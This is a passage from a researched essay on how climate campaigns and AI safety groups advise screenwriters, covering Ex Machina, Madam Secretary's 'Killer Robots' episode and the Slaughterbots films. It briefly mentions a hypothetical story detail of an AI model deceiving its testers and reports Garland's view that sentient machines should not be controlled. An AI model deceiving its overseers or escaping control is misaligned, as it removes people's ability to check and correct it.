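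Fellows keep all rights to their scripts, according to NRDC (2022). That year NRDC also paid for the first month's hosting and one evaluation for the first 400 entries on the Black List, a website where producers look for unmade scripts. Each fellow works with an established mentor. For the fifth round, NRDC recruited Lucia Aniello of *Hacks*, the comedian Nick Kroll and Chris Sanders, who made *The Wild Robot*, as mentors. Fellows leave with a better script and some introductions, but they still have to find a studio to make it.

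### Counting climate on screen

*A Glaring Absence* (Giaccardi, Rogers and Rosenthal, 2022) measured how often scripts referred to the climate before the playbook existed. The researchers worked at the Norman Lear Center, an entertainment research center at the University of Southern California, with support from Good Energy. They searched the scripts of 37,453 television episodes and films from 2016 to 2020 for 36 terms, including "fossil fuel", "sea level" and "global warming". The terms appeared in 1,046 scripts, or 2.8%, and only 0.6% of scripts contained the phrase "climate change". The word "dog" was almost 13 times as common as all 36 terms combined.

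The method is crude. The researchers did not check whether each mention concerned the climate, so a superhero's promise to save the planet from aliens would count. The method also misses a flooded city shown in a film unless someone uses a listed term. A few programs can also shift the results. *Madam Secretary*, a CBS political drama, alone had more climate mentions than any rival broadcast network.

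Giaccardi and colleagues also surveyed viewers who were alarmed, concerned or cautious about global warming, a group that made up about three-quarters of Americans at the time. Nearly half wanted fictional films and shows with climate storylines. The result is useful to a producer who wants to reach sympathetic viewers, but it doesn't show how the remaining quarter of Americans would react.

In November 2026 the Lear Center and Good Energy released a second count of scripts that mention climate terms. The share was 3.2%, up 14% from the earlier figure, according to Marketplace's *Hollywood is talking (slightly) more about climate change* (2026). The sample was 35,120 scripts from 2021 to 2024, according to tvxs.gr's *Κλιματική κρίση / «Πρωταγωνιστεί» σε ταινίες και σειρές αλλά κάτι λείπει* (2026). In a sample of that size, the gain of 0.4 percentage points equals roughly 140 scripts.

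Cynthia Littleton, co-editor-in-chief of the trade magazine Variety, told Marketplace that the increase matched an enormous growth in production. That could explain more mentions but not a larger share, and the second sample was slightly smaller than the first. Littleton also found the newer references less "on the nose", as the playbook recommends. The playbook may have helped, though writers who have lived through fires and heat waves might have added such references without any advice.

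Parrot Analytics' *Why climate change on screen is still an inconvenient truth* is less encouraging. The company, which sells entertainment data, found that climate-related titles made up just under 1% of the supply of films between 2018 and 2024, and that the share had been falling since 2021. Both trends are possible if climate is appearing more often as a detail and less often as a main subject.

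This may have changed again in 2026, after both datasets end. Heatmap News' *There Are Suddenly a Lot of Climate Movies* (2026) describes a surge of climate films, although its critic was wary of the genre and complained that climate protagonists on television are often "mouthpieces for big ideas". *Digger*, in which Tom Cruise plays an oil magnate, flopped at the box office. One flop is weak evidence, but it helps explain the case for a passing reference in a popular comedy.

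Mental health campaigners have reported a larger change. Lear Center researchers compared scripts from before and after the 2021 release of a Mental Health Media Guide for the industry, and USC Annenberg reported a 39% increase in their keyword analysis. However, the guide appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, when mental health was already a common topic. A before-and-after count can't separate the guide's influence from the pandemic's, and the climate figures have the same weakness.

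### The Climate Reality Check

Good Energy and Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, a professor at Colby College, devised a second measure, the Climate Reality Check, which people can apply without access to a script database. They modeled it on the Bechdel-Wallace test, a short test of how films represent women. A story passes if climate change exists in its world and a character knows about it. The check applies only to stories set on Earth in the recent past, the present or the future.

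Schneider-Mayerson's team first applied it to 250 of the most popular films released between 2013 and 2022. Good Energy has since published results for each year's Oscar-nominated features.

| Films | Eligible | Climate change exists | A character also knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular films, 2013–2022 | 250 | 32 (12.8%) | 24 (9.6%) |
| Oscar nominees, 2024 | 13 | 3 (23%) | 3 (23%) |
| Oscar nominees, 2025 | 10 | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
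| Oscar nominees, 2026 | 16 | 5 (31%) | 4 (25%) |

In the larger sample, the share of films that met both criteria rose from 5.6% in 2013–2017 to 13.6% in 2018–2022. Almost all of that rise came before Good Energy published its playbook.

The Oscar results are much less informative because so few films are eligible that a single title moves the result by six to ten percentage points. Ethos' *Hollywood Is Finally Facing the Climate Crisis Head-On* (2026) reported a record 31% for 2026, but that figure includes *Sirāt*, a film in which no character explicitly mentions the climate. Under the original two criteria, the rate was 25%, slightly above 2024's 23%. Good Energy had hoped for 50% by 2027.

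Schneider-Mayerson told LAist that the test was "an incredibly low bar". In the slasher comedy *Happy Death Day*, a student relives the same day and keeps passing an activist who wants to stop global warming. The researchers counted this as six mentions because the day repeats, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Is the Backdrop to Our Lives*. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* passed because an official warns of a coming war over a "rapidly shrinking ecosystem", although the film's enemy is a rogue AI.

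Applying the test takes judgment. Good Good Good's *A record number of Oscar-nominated films acknowledge climate change this year* argued that *One Battle After Another* should have passed, though it was not among the five films Good Energy passed. Good Energy also advertises that films with a climate-aware character earned 10% more at the box office, but it compared only 20 such films, and a few big franchises could account for the difference. None of these results shows which climate references, if any, came from a campaigner's advice.

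### What carries over to AI

AI is a harder subject for this kind of campaign than climate change, and climate change is harder than drunk driving. Winsten did not have to persuade anyone that drunk drivers kill people. Climate advisers can cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body of leading climate scientists from 195 countries, to assure writers that their advice is not based on a private theory. Scientific agreement has not ended the political dispute, however. In a poll cited by Giaccardi and colleagues, 94% of Democratic voters but only 41% of Republicans called climate change at least a moderately big problem.

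An AI adviser can give a writer similar assurance about how a system might do harm, but two experts might give opposite notes on the chance of extinction. Even the two experts who checked *Writing Doom* disagreed over parts of the script.

Climate damage is also easier to film. *The Lost Bus* recreates the 2018 fire in Paradise, California, which killed 85 people. In *Nyad*, a swimmer nearly dies from a jellyfish sting, and her coach blames global warming for the animal's presence. AI also has visible effects that screenwriters could already use, such as lost jobs and faked videos. But a campaign that relied on these examples might strengthen the concerns people already have and do little to raise concern about the risk that most troubles the safety groups.

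Health and climate campaigns differ most in what viewers can do in response. Choosing a designated driver takes almost no effort, and a group of friends can do it the same evening. Climate campaigners have weaker suggestions, such as cycling or eating less meat, and films rarely show them. Of the 250 films in the Colby study, 9.6% showed a character riding a bicycle. According to tvxs.gr, the Lear Center complains in its latest report that scripts dwell on consequences and individual acts more than on large-scale solutions, so climate campaigners may be dissatisfied even when a film shows such an act at their request.

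AI safety groups have almost nothing comparable to offer. Giving up chatbots would not noticeably delay superintelligence. The useful actions are political, such as signing a statement or calling a legislator. A character who calls a senator about AI would look like an advertisement, unlike one who orders a soda. An employee who tries to stop a dangerous product makes a better scene, and the script of *Alignment* uses one, but few viewers work at AI companies and could follow that example.

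The climate campaigns' use of background details works only partly for AI. Joyner's comparison with cell phones suits AI at least as well as it suits the climate, because a present-day office drama without a chatbot already looks slightly dated. But a chatbot that drafts an email on screen shows only that AI exists. A writer could hint at the risk with a radio report about a model that deceived its testers, or with a character's sister who has just resigned from an AI company. Such details fit many plots but, unlike a solar panel, they need a line or two of explanation.

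The Climate Reality Check would also need a different test for AI, because every Terminator film would pass "AI exists, and a character knows it." Climate campaigners mostly complain that their subject is missing from the screen, whereas Javorsky objects to how AI is portrayed. A stricter test might require the system to do harm without hating anyone, although Skynet would pass that too if skluug is right about its motives. Keyword searches would also return false matches, since "artificial intelligence" would pick up every joke about a chatbot and "misalignment" would match scenes about cars or dentistry. AI groups would probably have to pay people to watch the films and judge them.

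AI safety groups could copy the climate groups' services with fewer changes. Expert readers, a free guide, workshops and grants that leave the rights with the writer would all work for AI, provided that the experts admit where they disagree. The first Lear Center count covered scripts from before the playbook, which gave later researchers a baseline. Without a similar early count, an AI group that advises writers will find it hard to show later that anything changed. Harvard's access to television will be harder to reproduce, because streaming has divided the audience that three networks once shared.

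AI campaigners draw on this tradition more visibly in their choice of partners than in their published arguments. The Future of Life Institute partnered on a screenwriting contest with Hollywood, Health & Society, a program of the Norman Lear Center, which also counts the climate keywords. According to the center's *Climate Change & Storytelling* page, the program offers climate writers tip sheets, meetings and contests. For groups that brief screenwriters, the designated-driver campaign is a closer precedent than the asteroid films Toby Ord discusses, because Winsten asked writers for a specific change and could count the episodes that contained it.

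## How researchers advise writers on AI films and series

Researchers who advise on films and series about AI mostly wait for a writer to call them, whereas Jay Winsten went to television writers with a request. American writers can call the Science & Entertainment Exchange, a free service that the National Academy of Sciences has run since 2008. The Academy is a private nonprofit that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the country on science. The Exchange was partly inspired by *Minority Report*. Neil Gershenfeld of MIT, one of the experts who helped Steven Spielberg's team imagine the film's future, described the experience to Ann Merchant, who works in the Academy's communications office.

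### From the phone call to the finished script

Levine, writing for the American Physical Society, said a consultation begins when a writer, producer or game designer calls a hotline with a question. Rick Loverd, the program's director, then searches a large database of scientists and engineers for a volunteer who suits the project. He prefers the two sides to meet in person and will fly an expert in from another part of the country.

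Matching consultants with writers depends on temperament as well as knowledge. In *The Science & Entertainment Exchange*, Science & Film's interview with the program's staff, Merchant said they choose consultants who accept that a plausible answer is sometimes more useful to a story than a strictly accurate one. In her slides *The National Academy of Sciences Wants to Go to Hollywood!* (2018), she wrote "We are not the accuracy police!" in capital letters as a note to herself.

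In the briefing, the expert therefore starts from what the writers have already decided. In Loverd's example, if the writers agree that Superman flies, the conversation is about how to ground the rest of his mission. Similarly, an AI researcher whose writers want a conscious machine would accept that premise and help with how the machine escapes from the laboratory.

The Exchange's favorite success came from Marvel's *Thor* films. Sean Carroll, then a physicist at Caltech, suggested linking the film's fantasy world to the real one through an Einstein-Rosen bridge, a hypothetical tunnel through space and time. He also suggested making Natalie Portman's character, a nurse in the comic books, an astrophysicist. The production took both suggestions, which gave the film a route between its two worlds and a character who could explain it. An adviser who asks a writer to remove a robot's hatred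 of humanity is removing part of the plot, and will probably need to offer a replacement.

A researcher's suggestions can be lost even after a writer accepts them. Merchant told the John Templeton Foundation that "Hollywood is a meat grinder" in which a script passes through many hands, including those of studio executives. A writer may put the best part of a conversation with a researcher into a draft without knowing what will remain on screen.

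The program's counts cover only the start of this process. Its staff told Science & Film that they had worked on nearly 1,400 projects. Merchant's slides from October 2018 list 2,800 consultations, and the Exchange now reports more than 4,000. A consultation can be anything from a quick fact check to a special briefing, and the totals don't show how many scripts changed or how many were about AI. The staff's list of highlights includes *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Even after the consultation, the film's villain was an AI in a metal body that decides to exterminate humanity. The expert's recommendations for the film are not public.

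The Exchange also holds events to interest writers in subjects they would not have asked about. If it only answered the phone, Merchant said, "we'd only be answering questions about black holes and murder." At one event, more than 40 writers, directors and producers met at the home of Jon Spaihts, a screenwriter on *Dune* and *Prometheus*, to hear a cognitive scientist and an anthropologist talk about animal and other minds. But the guests asked whether AI would destroy the planet, how long that might take, and why people work on it if so many expect it to cause human extinction. AI safety groups apparently do not have to create interest in AI risk, at least among people who go to such events.

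### The Future of Life Institute's grant to Hollywood, Health & Society

Hollywood, Health & Society at the University of Southern California offers a similar service for storylines on health, safety and security. Kate Folb, who runs it, told the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works on nuclear weapons, that experts can come into the writers' room and help them "get it right". The service is free to the industry, so it depends on funding from outside the industry.

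The Future of Life Institute's *University of Southern California* (2023) reports that the institute contributed $170,000 to the program. The grant was meant to educate people about the risks of nuclear weapons and about irresponsible uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, and to encourage positive visions of a future with responsible AI development. The stated purposes do not mention misalignment or superintelligence. That may have been sensible, since a program that advises on security storylines can easily find an expert on drones, and writers already understand the purpose of weapons.

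The two organizations also met in public. On June 8, 2022, Hollywood, Health & Society held its first live event in more than two years, a panel on the roof of the Petersen Automotive Museum in Los Angeles. Writers Guild of America East's *From Slaughterbots to Utopias* (2022) lists four speakers:

- Keith Eisner, a television writer and producer who had run the political drama *Designated Survivor*
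- Naren Shankar, executive producer of the science fiction series *The Expanse*
- Emilia Javorsky, who then led FLI's work against autonomous weapons
- Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, then its head of policy and strategy

John Horn, an entertainment reporter for the public radio station KPCC, moderated the panel. Half the panelists came from one campaigning organization and the other half were writers, so nobody represented an army or an AI company.

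Hollywood, Health & Society's *Slaughterbots to Utopias* is almost entirely about weapons. It mentions drones in Ukraine that can circle for hours before diving on a target. Horn told the panel that Axon, which makes the Taser, had proposed putting drones with stun guns in schools to stop gunmen. Nine of the 12 members of the company's ethics board resigned in protest, and Axon put the project on hold. A screenwriter could use this story almost unchanged, because the board members had to choose between keeping their seats and acting on their objections.

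FLI emphasized the utopias. In the *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) took the event as a sign that Hollywood writers were also excited about hopeful futures, and directed readers to the BlueSky contest. Two writers on a panel are weak evidence of what Hollywood writers think, but the event gave FLI's staff an evening with people who run television series, access that is otherwise hard to get.

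### The "Killer Robots" episode of *Madam Secretary*

Eisner was on the panel because he had already written about autonomous weapons. His episode of *Madam Secretary*, "Killer Robots," aired on October 20, 2019. The series followed Elizabeth McCord, a secretary of state who later becomes president. The writers had help from Mary Wareham and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, which had campaigned against such weapons since 2012. The two visited the writing team by invitation in June 2019, according to the organization's *‘Killer Robots’ Debate Hits the Small Screen* (2019). Human Rights Watch doesn't claim to have suggested the subject.

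In the episode, President McCord wants to capture the person behind an attack on the United Nations and considers sending autonomous weapons. After arguing with her advisers about law, ethics and accountability, she sends a team of Navy SEALs instead. She then uses the affair to get the United States, China and Russia to agree to a ban.

Human Rights Watch was delighted, but pointed out that the real governments were far from such an agreement. China supported a ban only on using the weapons, not on developing or producing them. The United States, Russia and a few other countries had blocked treaty negotiations that August. The script is careful about the arguments against the weapons but very optimistic about the diplomacy. An adviser interested only in accuracy might have objected to the ending, but it advertised the treaty the campaign wanted.

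The dialogue contains some evidence of influence. In her address to the nation, McCord says that "meaningful human control" safeguards our survival. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had used that phrase for years, but Eisner could have found it in news reports on the subject. Hollywood, Health & Society's *Madam Secretary, Nuclear Threats and International Security* lists Human Rights Watch's arms division and Maynard Holliday of the US Department of Defense among the experts who briefed the show's writers. That list covers several storylines, so it doesn't establish that Holliday worked on this one. The program describes the episode's weapons as tiny drones that use facial recognition to hunt people. FLI's film *Slaughterbots*, released two years earlier, features the same weapon.

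The public account of the "Killer Robots" visit comes from the visitors. The evidence is firmer for an earlier episode of the same series, because the production itself confirmed what the advisers had asked for and how the writers responded. The script placed human-rights abuses in a particular country. OutRight, an organization that defends LGBTQ people, warned that the attention would probably make matters worse for the people it was meant to help, and the writers substituted another country. Lori McCreary, an executive producer, described the change in TVLine's *Madam Secretary's Sara Ramirez, EP Lori McCreary Tee Up 'Roller Coaster Ride'* (2018).

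The episode won a Sentinel Award in October 2020. Hollywood, Health & Society's *2020 Sentinel Awards* (2020) lists it under national security, as one of 13 honorees. Hollywood, Health & Society gives the awards and had arranged advice for the series, so it was partly praising its own work. The program studied how "Night Watch", an episode about a false nuclear alarm, affected viewers' knowledge and attitudes, but it reports no such study of "Killer Robots".

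### Murray Shanahan and *Ex Machina*

Alex Garland, the writer of *Ex Machina* (2015), and an adviser on the film have both described how the advising came about. In the film, Caleb, a young programmer, spends a week at the home of Nathan, a technology magnate, to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious. Garland had read *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, a book on consciousness by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. The book "crystallised his thinking", according to the college's *DoC Academic advises top film director for "Ex Machina"Sci-Fi film*, and Garland emailed Shanahan.

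Shanahan said in the Y Combinator podcast interview *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017) that the script was "95% done" when he first saw it. He corrected a few small phrases and met Garland several times during the making of the film to talk about consciousness and AI. He wasn't sure he had ever officially been a scientific adviser, and said he had more or less grabbed the title. He thought his main contribution was having written the book.

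A more substantial correction seems to have come from someone other than Shanahan. In a Turing test, a judge talks to a human and a machine without seeing either and tries to tell which is which. Garland explained in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots* that a reader of his script objected that the test has to be blind, whereas Caleb can see that Ava is a robot. Garland responded by adding a speech in which a character says that Ava would pass a Turing test and that Caleb's job is to decide what comes after it. Shanahan names this exchange as his favorite in the film and credits Garland with it, which he would be unlikely to do if he had suggested the correction himself. The correction also improved the drama by making Caleb's task stranger and harder.

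Garland wanted such objections. He regretted writing an earlier film, *Sunshine*, without getting its science properly checked. For *Ex Machina*, he sent the script to Shanahan and a couple of other people.

Only one of Shanahan's disagreements with Garland affected the meaning of the film. Near the end, after Ava has escaped, she looks around and smiles to herself. Shanahan saw an early version and told Garland to cut the smile because it was "too human", but Garland kept it. As Shanahan understood him, Garland leaned toward the view that Ava is conscious in the way people are, and a private smile is evidence for that, since she has nobody to deceive with it.

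The filmmakers also cut an idea from the script's final scene, in which the audience would see the world as Ava does, through waveforms and facial recognition data, and find it utterly alien. They tried a rough version before dropping it. Shanahan didn't know exactly why, but suspected that they couldn't make it work on screen. Both decisions made it easier to see Ava as a wronged person and harder to see her as a machine with aims unlike ours. People who worry about misalignment would have preferred the second reading.

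Garland gave Shanahan a free hand with only one detail, a window of computer code in a scene where Caleb reprograms the security system. As a joke, Shanahan wrote a short program that appears to do something with prime numbers but prints the ISBN of his book when run. Viewers worked this out from a pirated copy before the DVD came out, and criticized his coding style.

Garland's opinions about AI risk were his own. In the Scientific American interview, he brought up the open letter that AI scientists had signed after a January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, the same FLI letter that had led to the alarming headlines. As he recalled it, its signatories promised that AI systems would do what people want. Garland accepted this for machines without self-awareness, but he argued that a sentient machine would have rights and that its makers should not try to control it. If FLI had supplied the film's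 advisers, it might have helped him argue more precisely against its own position.

### Late advice, no veto and the use of a name

Advisers often join a project late, as Shanahan did, which limits what they can change. Suzy Shepherd also got an important note late, but she could still add a speech to *Writing Doom* because she controlled the film, which was short and set in one room. Once a studio has hired actors and built sets, an adviser can still correct a phrase, but changing the machine's motives would mean rewriting the plot. Loverd told Levine that a conversation can affect how the public sees a science if it comes "at a critical moment in the story". However, writers decide when to call, and many will look for an expert only when they have a script to check.

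Advisers also have no veto. Merchant tells the Exchange's scientists that "your job is not to write the story", and that they should give the writers raw material to shape. Writers probably invite advisers only on this condition, since they have little reason to bring in someone who can block a script. Garland could listen to Shanahan's complaint about the smile without risk because he was free to ignore it.

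Advisers do give up some control over how their names are used. When the Exchange began, scientists worried that it would damage the Academy's reputation and, in Merchant's words, "give tacit permission to Hollywood to run rampant". *Ex Machina* shows how an adviser's name can suggest a larger contribution than he made. In *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina*, Smith introduced Shanahan as the film's scientific adviser, and Shanahan later appeared at special screenings and in numerous interviews. He admired the film and was frank about how little he had changed, so nobody was seriously misled. With a worse film and a less candid adviser, audiences could easily take the credit as a guarantee of the science.

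This is harder to check because the Exchange signs many nondisclosure agreements. Merchant doubted that audiences needed to know about its work at all. An unpaid expert who answers a question has much less influence than a sponsor such as FLI, whose paid online creators must disclose its support. But viewers have some interest in knowing when an advocacy group supplied the expert.

A film's publicity can be more useful to an adviser than giving notes on the script. Shanahan valued the screenings and interviews as a chance to discuss real issues in his field with the public, and nobody could rewrite his remarks the way a studio can rewrite a script. Merchant has also noticed that a film's release gives scientists a chance to explain the actual science to journalists.

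### Starting from a research paper at Stanford

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI tried to avoid the problem of late advice by bringing in researchers before there was a script. In the summer of 2024, it invited 11 science fiction filmmakers and AI researchers to a day-and-a-half workshop called Stories for the Future. According to Levent's *Stories for the Future 2024* (2025), each researcher worked with a writer to turn a research paper into a written scene. AI had to appear in the scene in some form, but it could not be about whether an AI is a person or about AI as a threat.

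Those two bans exclude *Ex Machina* and the Terminator films, and would have forced the writers to look for something less familiar. They also exclude *Writing Doom* and nearly every other story an AI safety organization would pay for. Stanford wanted a wider range of stories about AI, much as the Royal Society had recommended, and that aim only partly overlaps with warning people about catastrophe.

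John Thickstun, a computer scientist now at Cornell, was paired with Sophie Barthes, who directed *The Pod Generation*, a film about artificial wombs. They used his paper on watermarking, which hides a signal in machine-written text so that people can later identify its source. In Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Ethics of AI through Narrative* (2025), Thickstun called the result "our goofy watermarking auditors idea". The idea could still work as a story, since an auditor who looks for hidden messages does much the same work as a detective.

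Thickstun found the work hard, and it gave him sympathy for screenwriters who get technology wrong. He had wanted to stay faithful to the paper and saw how easily drama could take priority over accuracy. Barthes thought the work was hard because AI feels abstract and a filmmaker must not lecture. Both complained that they had too little time to write the scene. Barthes remembered having about 10 minutes, and Thickstun agreed that it felt that short, though he was fairly sure they had longer.

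He had arrived hoping for more positive stories about technology, but another participant told him that a writer who produced only those would feel like "a shill" for the companies that build it. He was still thinking about the remark months later. Barthes wanted truthful stories more than hopeful ones.

The workshop introduced people to each other, though at a day and a half it was never likely to produce a film. Barthes met the writer Alexander Weinstein there, and by April 2025 they were thinking about developing a project on AI together. If that film is made, the case that the workshop influenced it will be stronger than it is for most consultants, because the idea came up in conversation there.

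### Recent programs and what writers ask about now

AI companies have also begun to support stories about AI. Google's *A short film program to explore AI on screen* presents narrative film as a way to explore how people want to coexist with the technology. This is similar to what FLI says about hopeful futures, but the Stanford participant's remark about shills applies much more directly to Google because it sells AI.

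Much of the entertainment industry's own attention is on AI as a tool. The Television Academy held its third annual AI summit in March 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Summit Participants 2026* (2026) describes a day of applied uses and their effect on television, with participants such as the head of a studio that makes videos with AI. Hollywood, Health & Society has also returned to the subject, and its *Events* lists a webcast on how AI will change growing old, from predicting illness to virtual reality.

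TheWrap's *TV Writers Worry AI Will Replace Them* (2026) reports that TV writers are putting their fears of losing their jobs to AI on screen, and praises *The Comeback*, a comedy about the television business, for one of the most nuanced treatments. Writers fought for protections against AI in their 2023 strike and can draw on that experience without calling a hotline for expert advice. Researchers who want them to write about misalignment are therefore competing with a subject that writers know firsthand.

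## Slaughterbots and Artificial Escalation: short films made as advocacy

When Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, turned to film in 2017, he had already campaigned against autonomous weapons for four years by the usual methods. In 2015 he briefed diplomats in Geneva on how such weapons would work. Russell (2022) recalled in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that he was very popular afterward with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not with the Americans or the British. That summer 4,667 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban, but it did not win over the American or British governments either.

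Russell put some of the blame on the Terminator. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he described meeting a very senior US Defense Department official who had consulted his experts and assured Russell, in all seriousness, that autonomous weapons were not going to take over the world like Skynet. Russell was actually worried that weapons that need no pilot can be launched by the thousand, so a small group could kill as many people as it could afford to. He thought a film would make this clear.

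### How Russell and FLI made "Slaughterbots"

Russell took a one-page outline to Space Digital, a British film and effects company, which wrote and revised the script. By his account, little of his outline survived. The film's best-known idea, a chief executive who presents the weapon on stage as a new product, came entirely from the company. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded the film once the two sides had roughly agreed on a script. Professional filmmakers therefore supplied most of the story, although the campaigners controlled the message. Stewart Sugg directed the film, partly in Edinburgh, where the crew could find empty streets on a Sunday morning. Every drone is computer-generated, even the one in the executive's hand.

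The film lasts just under eight minutes. The head of a fictional company called StratoEnergetics shows a live audience a palm-sized drone with face recognition and a small explosive charge. It dodges his attempts to catch it, then blasts open the skull of a mannequin. He then offers the drones in bulk and claims a $25 million order could kill half a city. In his pitch, quoted by Business Insider, he says "Nuclear is obsolete" and invites customers to "release the swarm, and rest easy." In the film's other storyline, unknown attackers use the drones to kill members of the US Congress and then student activists in several countries.

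The product launch gives the film a natural way to explain the technology, which most writers of AI stories find difficult, because explaining it is the salesman's job. The story also needs no evil machine, since the drones do exactly what their buyers want. The writers gave their most doubtful claim, that nothing can stop the drones, to the salesman, who has a reason to exaggerate. When Crowder asked Russell whether he agreed with the claim, Russell replied "of course, he would say that", but added that he knew of no effective countermeasures.

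Russell appears as himself for the last forty seconds or so. He tells viewers that the film is "more than just speculation" because it shows existing technologies combined and miniaturized. He says that AI could benefit humanity enormously, even in defense, but that machines that choose whom to kill would devastate security and freedom. He warns that "the window to act is closing fast," in a passage reproduced by Common Dreams (2017). His address turns what would otherwise be a horror story into a film that makes factual claims other experts can dispute.

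*Slaughterbots* premiered in Geneva in November 2017, during a week of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The treaty's members had discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Cussins (2017) reported in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* that Russell presented the film at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. More than 70 countries took part in the talks, but that figure does not show how many of their diplomats attended the screening.

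*Slaughterbots* had hundreds of thousands of YouTube views by early December 2017 and more than two million by January 2018. *Drone Swarms*, a study for the US Air Force by Zachary Kallenborn, gives a total of more than 70 million views across several platforms by the end of 2018. FLI was still using that figure in November 2021, so it had probably stopped counting. View counts don't measure persuasion, so researchers have used survey experiments to study how killer-robot fiction affects opinion.

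### The argument in IEEE Spectrum

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the main criticism of Slaughterbots in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, in December 2017. Scharre had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In an extract published by CNAS (2017), he complained that the film's slick production helped to hide "its leaps of logic". Mind Matters (2018) reproduced the four assumptions he rejected: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defense would work, that terrorists would get the weapons, and that they could use them in large coordinated attacks.

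Russell and three FLI colleagues, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, replied in January 2018. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes long passages of their reply.

The two sides disagreed least about whether anyone could build the weapon. Scharre accepted that the technology existed. Russell had told Crowder that within a few months researchers could produce a drone that would fly into a building, recognize a particular person and hand them a rose. He guessed that an armed, mass-produced version would take less than two years in a crash program like the Manhattan Project. In April 2018 a Swiss government drone center tested a three-gram explosive charge on a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

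Russell cites a United Nations report that forces in Libya used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate, against retreating fighters in 2020. He treats this as proof that fully autonomous weapons exist, but the words he quotes from the report, "hunted down and remotely engaged", don't show whether a person approved each attack. *Drones* (2024), a post on a technology blog, judged that the war in Ukraine had not yet produced slaughterbots but had brought them much closer. Russell's two-year estimate assumed a crash program, so their absence in 2024 doesn't refute it.

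Scharre was most scornful about countermeasures. He pointed out that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and that even chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. The film's larger drones blow holes in walls to let the others in, but Scharre thought several layers of defense would counter this. Russell and his colleagues replied by citing the Blitz, the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. The British had every reason to find a defense, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties their countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective.

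The war in Ukraine fits Scharre's argument better than it fits the Blitz comparison. Choussat (2026) reported that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets because of jamming, microwave weapons, interceptors and nets similar to chicken wire. The drones that get through have still been decisive, and many of these defenses work only because a drone depends on a pilot and a radio link. As Scharre explained in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI War*, a 2024 essay in Foreign Affairs, armies in Ukraine learned to jam the link or find the operator, but an autonomous drone needs neither, so defenders have to find and destroy the drone itself. Soldiers at the front also expect an attack and can put up nets, while a university lecture hall usually has no such protection. Russell had objected to Crowder that defensive swarms would have to be in place almost everywhere.

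Russell and his colleagues replied that armed drones could become widely available, and pointed to weapons already on sale. The Switchblade, a small American drone designed to kill people, was in mass production and came with a launcher for several at once. It still needed a radio link, but in 2016 the US Air Force had released 103 unarmed Perdix drones from three fighter jets, and these coordinated their own flight. Russell and his colleagues argued that once a single operator could send thousands of armed drones, production would soar and each drone might cost less than an AK-47. At that price, the Islamic State's estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion would probably buy millions of them, if they reached the black market.

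Lawfare published an estimate that supports the same conclusion. Its contributor thought that he could fit a slaughterbot's computer and sensors into a package the size of a sugar cube, and that the weapons would not be hard to mass-produce. But he also feared that they were inevitable and wanted governments to plan for attacks on civilians.

The prediction about production has held up well. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more. *Drones* estimates that precision strikes have become ten to a hundred times cheaper, which puts them within reach of armed groups and even individuals. The prediction about terrorists has held up less well. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) noted that attackers had just sent 13 homemade drones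 against a Russian air base in Syria. He expected larger and more autonomous attacks, but none large enough to justify the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". In November 2021 a small drone carrying explosives failed to kill Iraq's prime minister, and Mexican cartels have attacked rivals from the air. These attacks are closer to what Scharre expected than to those in the film.

The phrase still has serious defenders outside FLI. Kallenborn argued in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, that governments should classify armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction. His argument is about what a large enough swarm could do, and armies are better placed than terrorists to build one.

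They also disagreed about whether a treaty would help. Scharre objected that a ban would not stop terrorists from making crude weapons at home. Russell had largely conceded this to Crowder, adding that somebody with a few dozen drones might as well pilot them. He wanted to prevent mass production. Chemical weapons are easy to make, he argued, but the treaty against them keeps large quantities off the market because chemical companies must check their customers. The comparison is weaker than it looked in 2017. Both armies in Ukraine have adapted small commercial drones, and making a piloted drone autonomous may mostly require software, which is harder to track than 500 tons of a chemical.

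Scharre's other legal objection was more awkward for the filmmakers, because a ban on indiscriminate weapons might not cover the drones in their film. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, but these drones kill exactly the people their users choose. Nobody can test the larger disagreement until a treaty exists. Scharre concluded that people who agree about what is technically possible can still disagree about how institutions will react (CNAS, February 2018).

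### The 2021 sequel

FLI's second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, came out on November 30, 2021, just before a CCW review conference. Its scenarios show autonomous weapons as a tool for any group that wants to attack a person or a population. FLI's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021) acknowledged that critics had called the first film unrealistic, but said such weapons had since appeared on the battlefield.

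More importantly, the sequel included a specific remedy. FLI took it from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which recommended a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover the drones in both films however accurate they were, which partly answers Scharre's objection. It would still allow autonomous defenses against missiles. Javorsky compared the proposed ban to the one on biological weapons, which she said helped biology keep its reputation as a science that cures disease.

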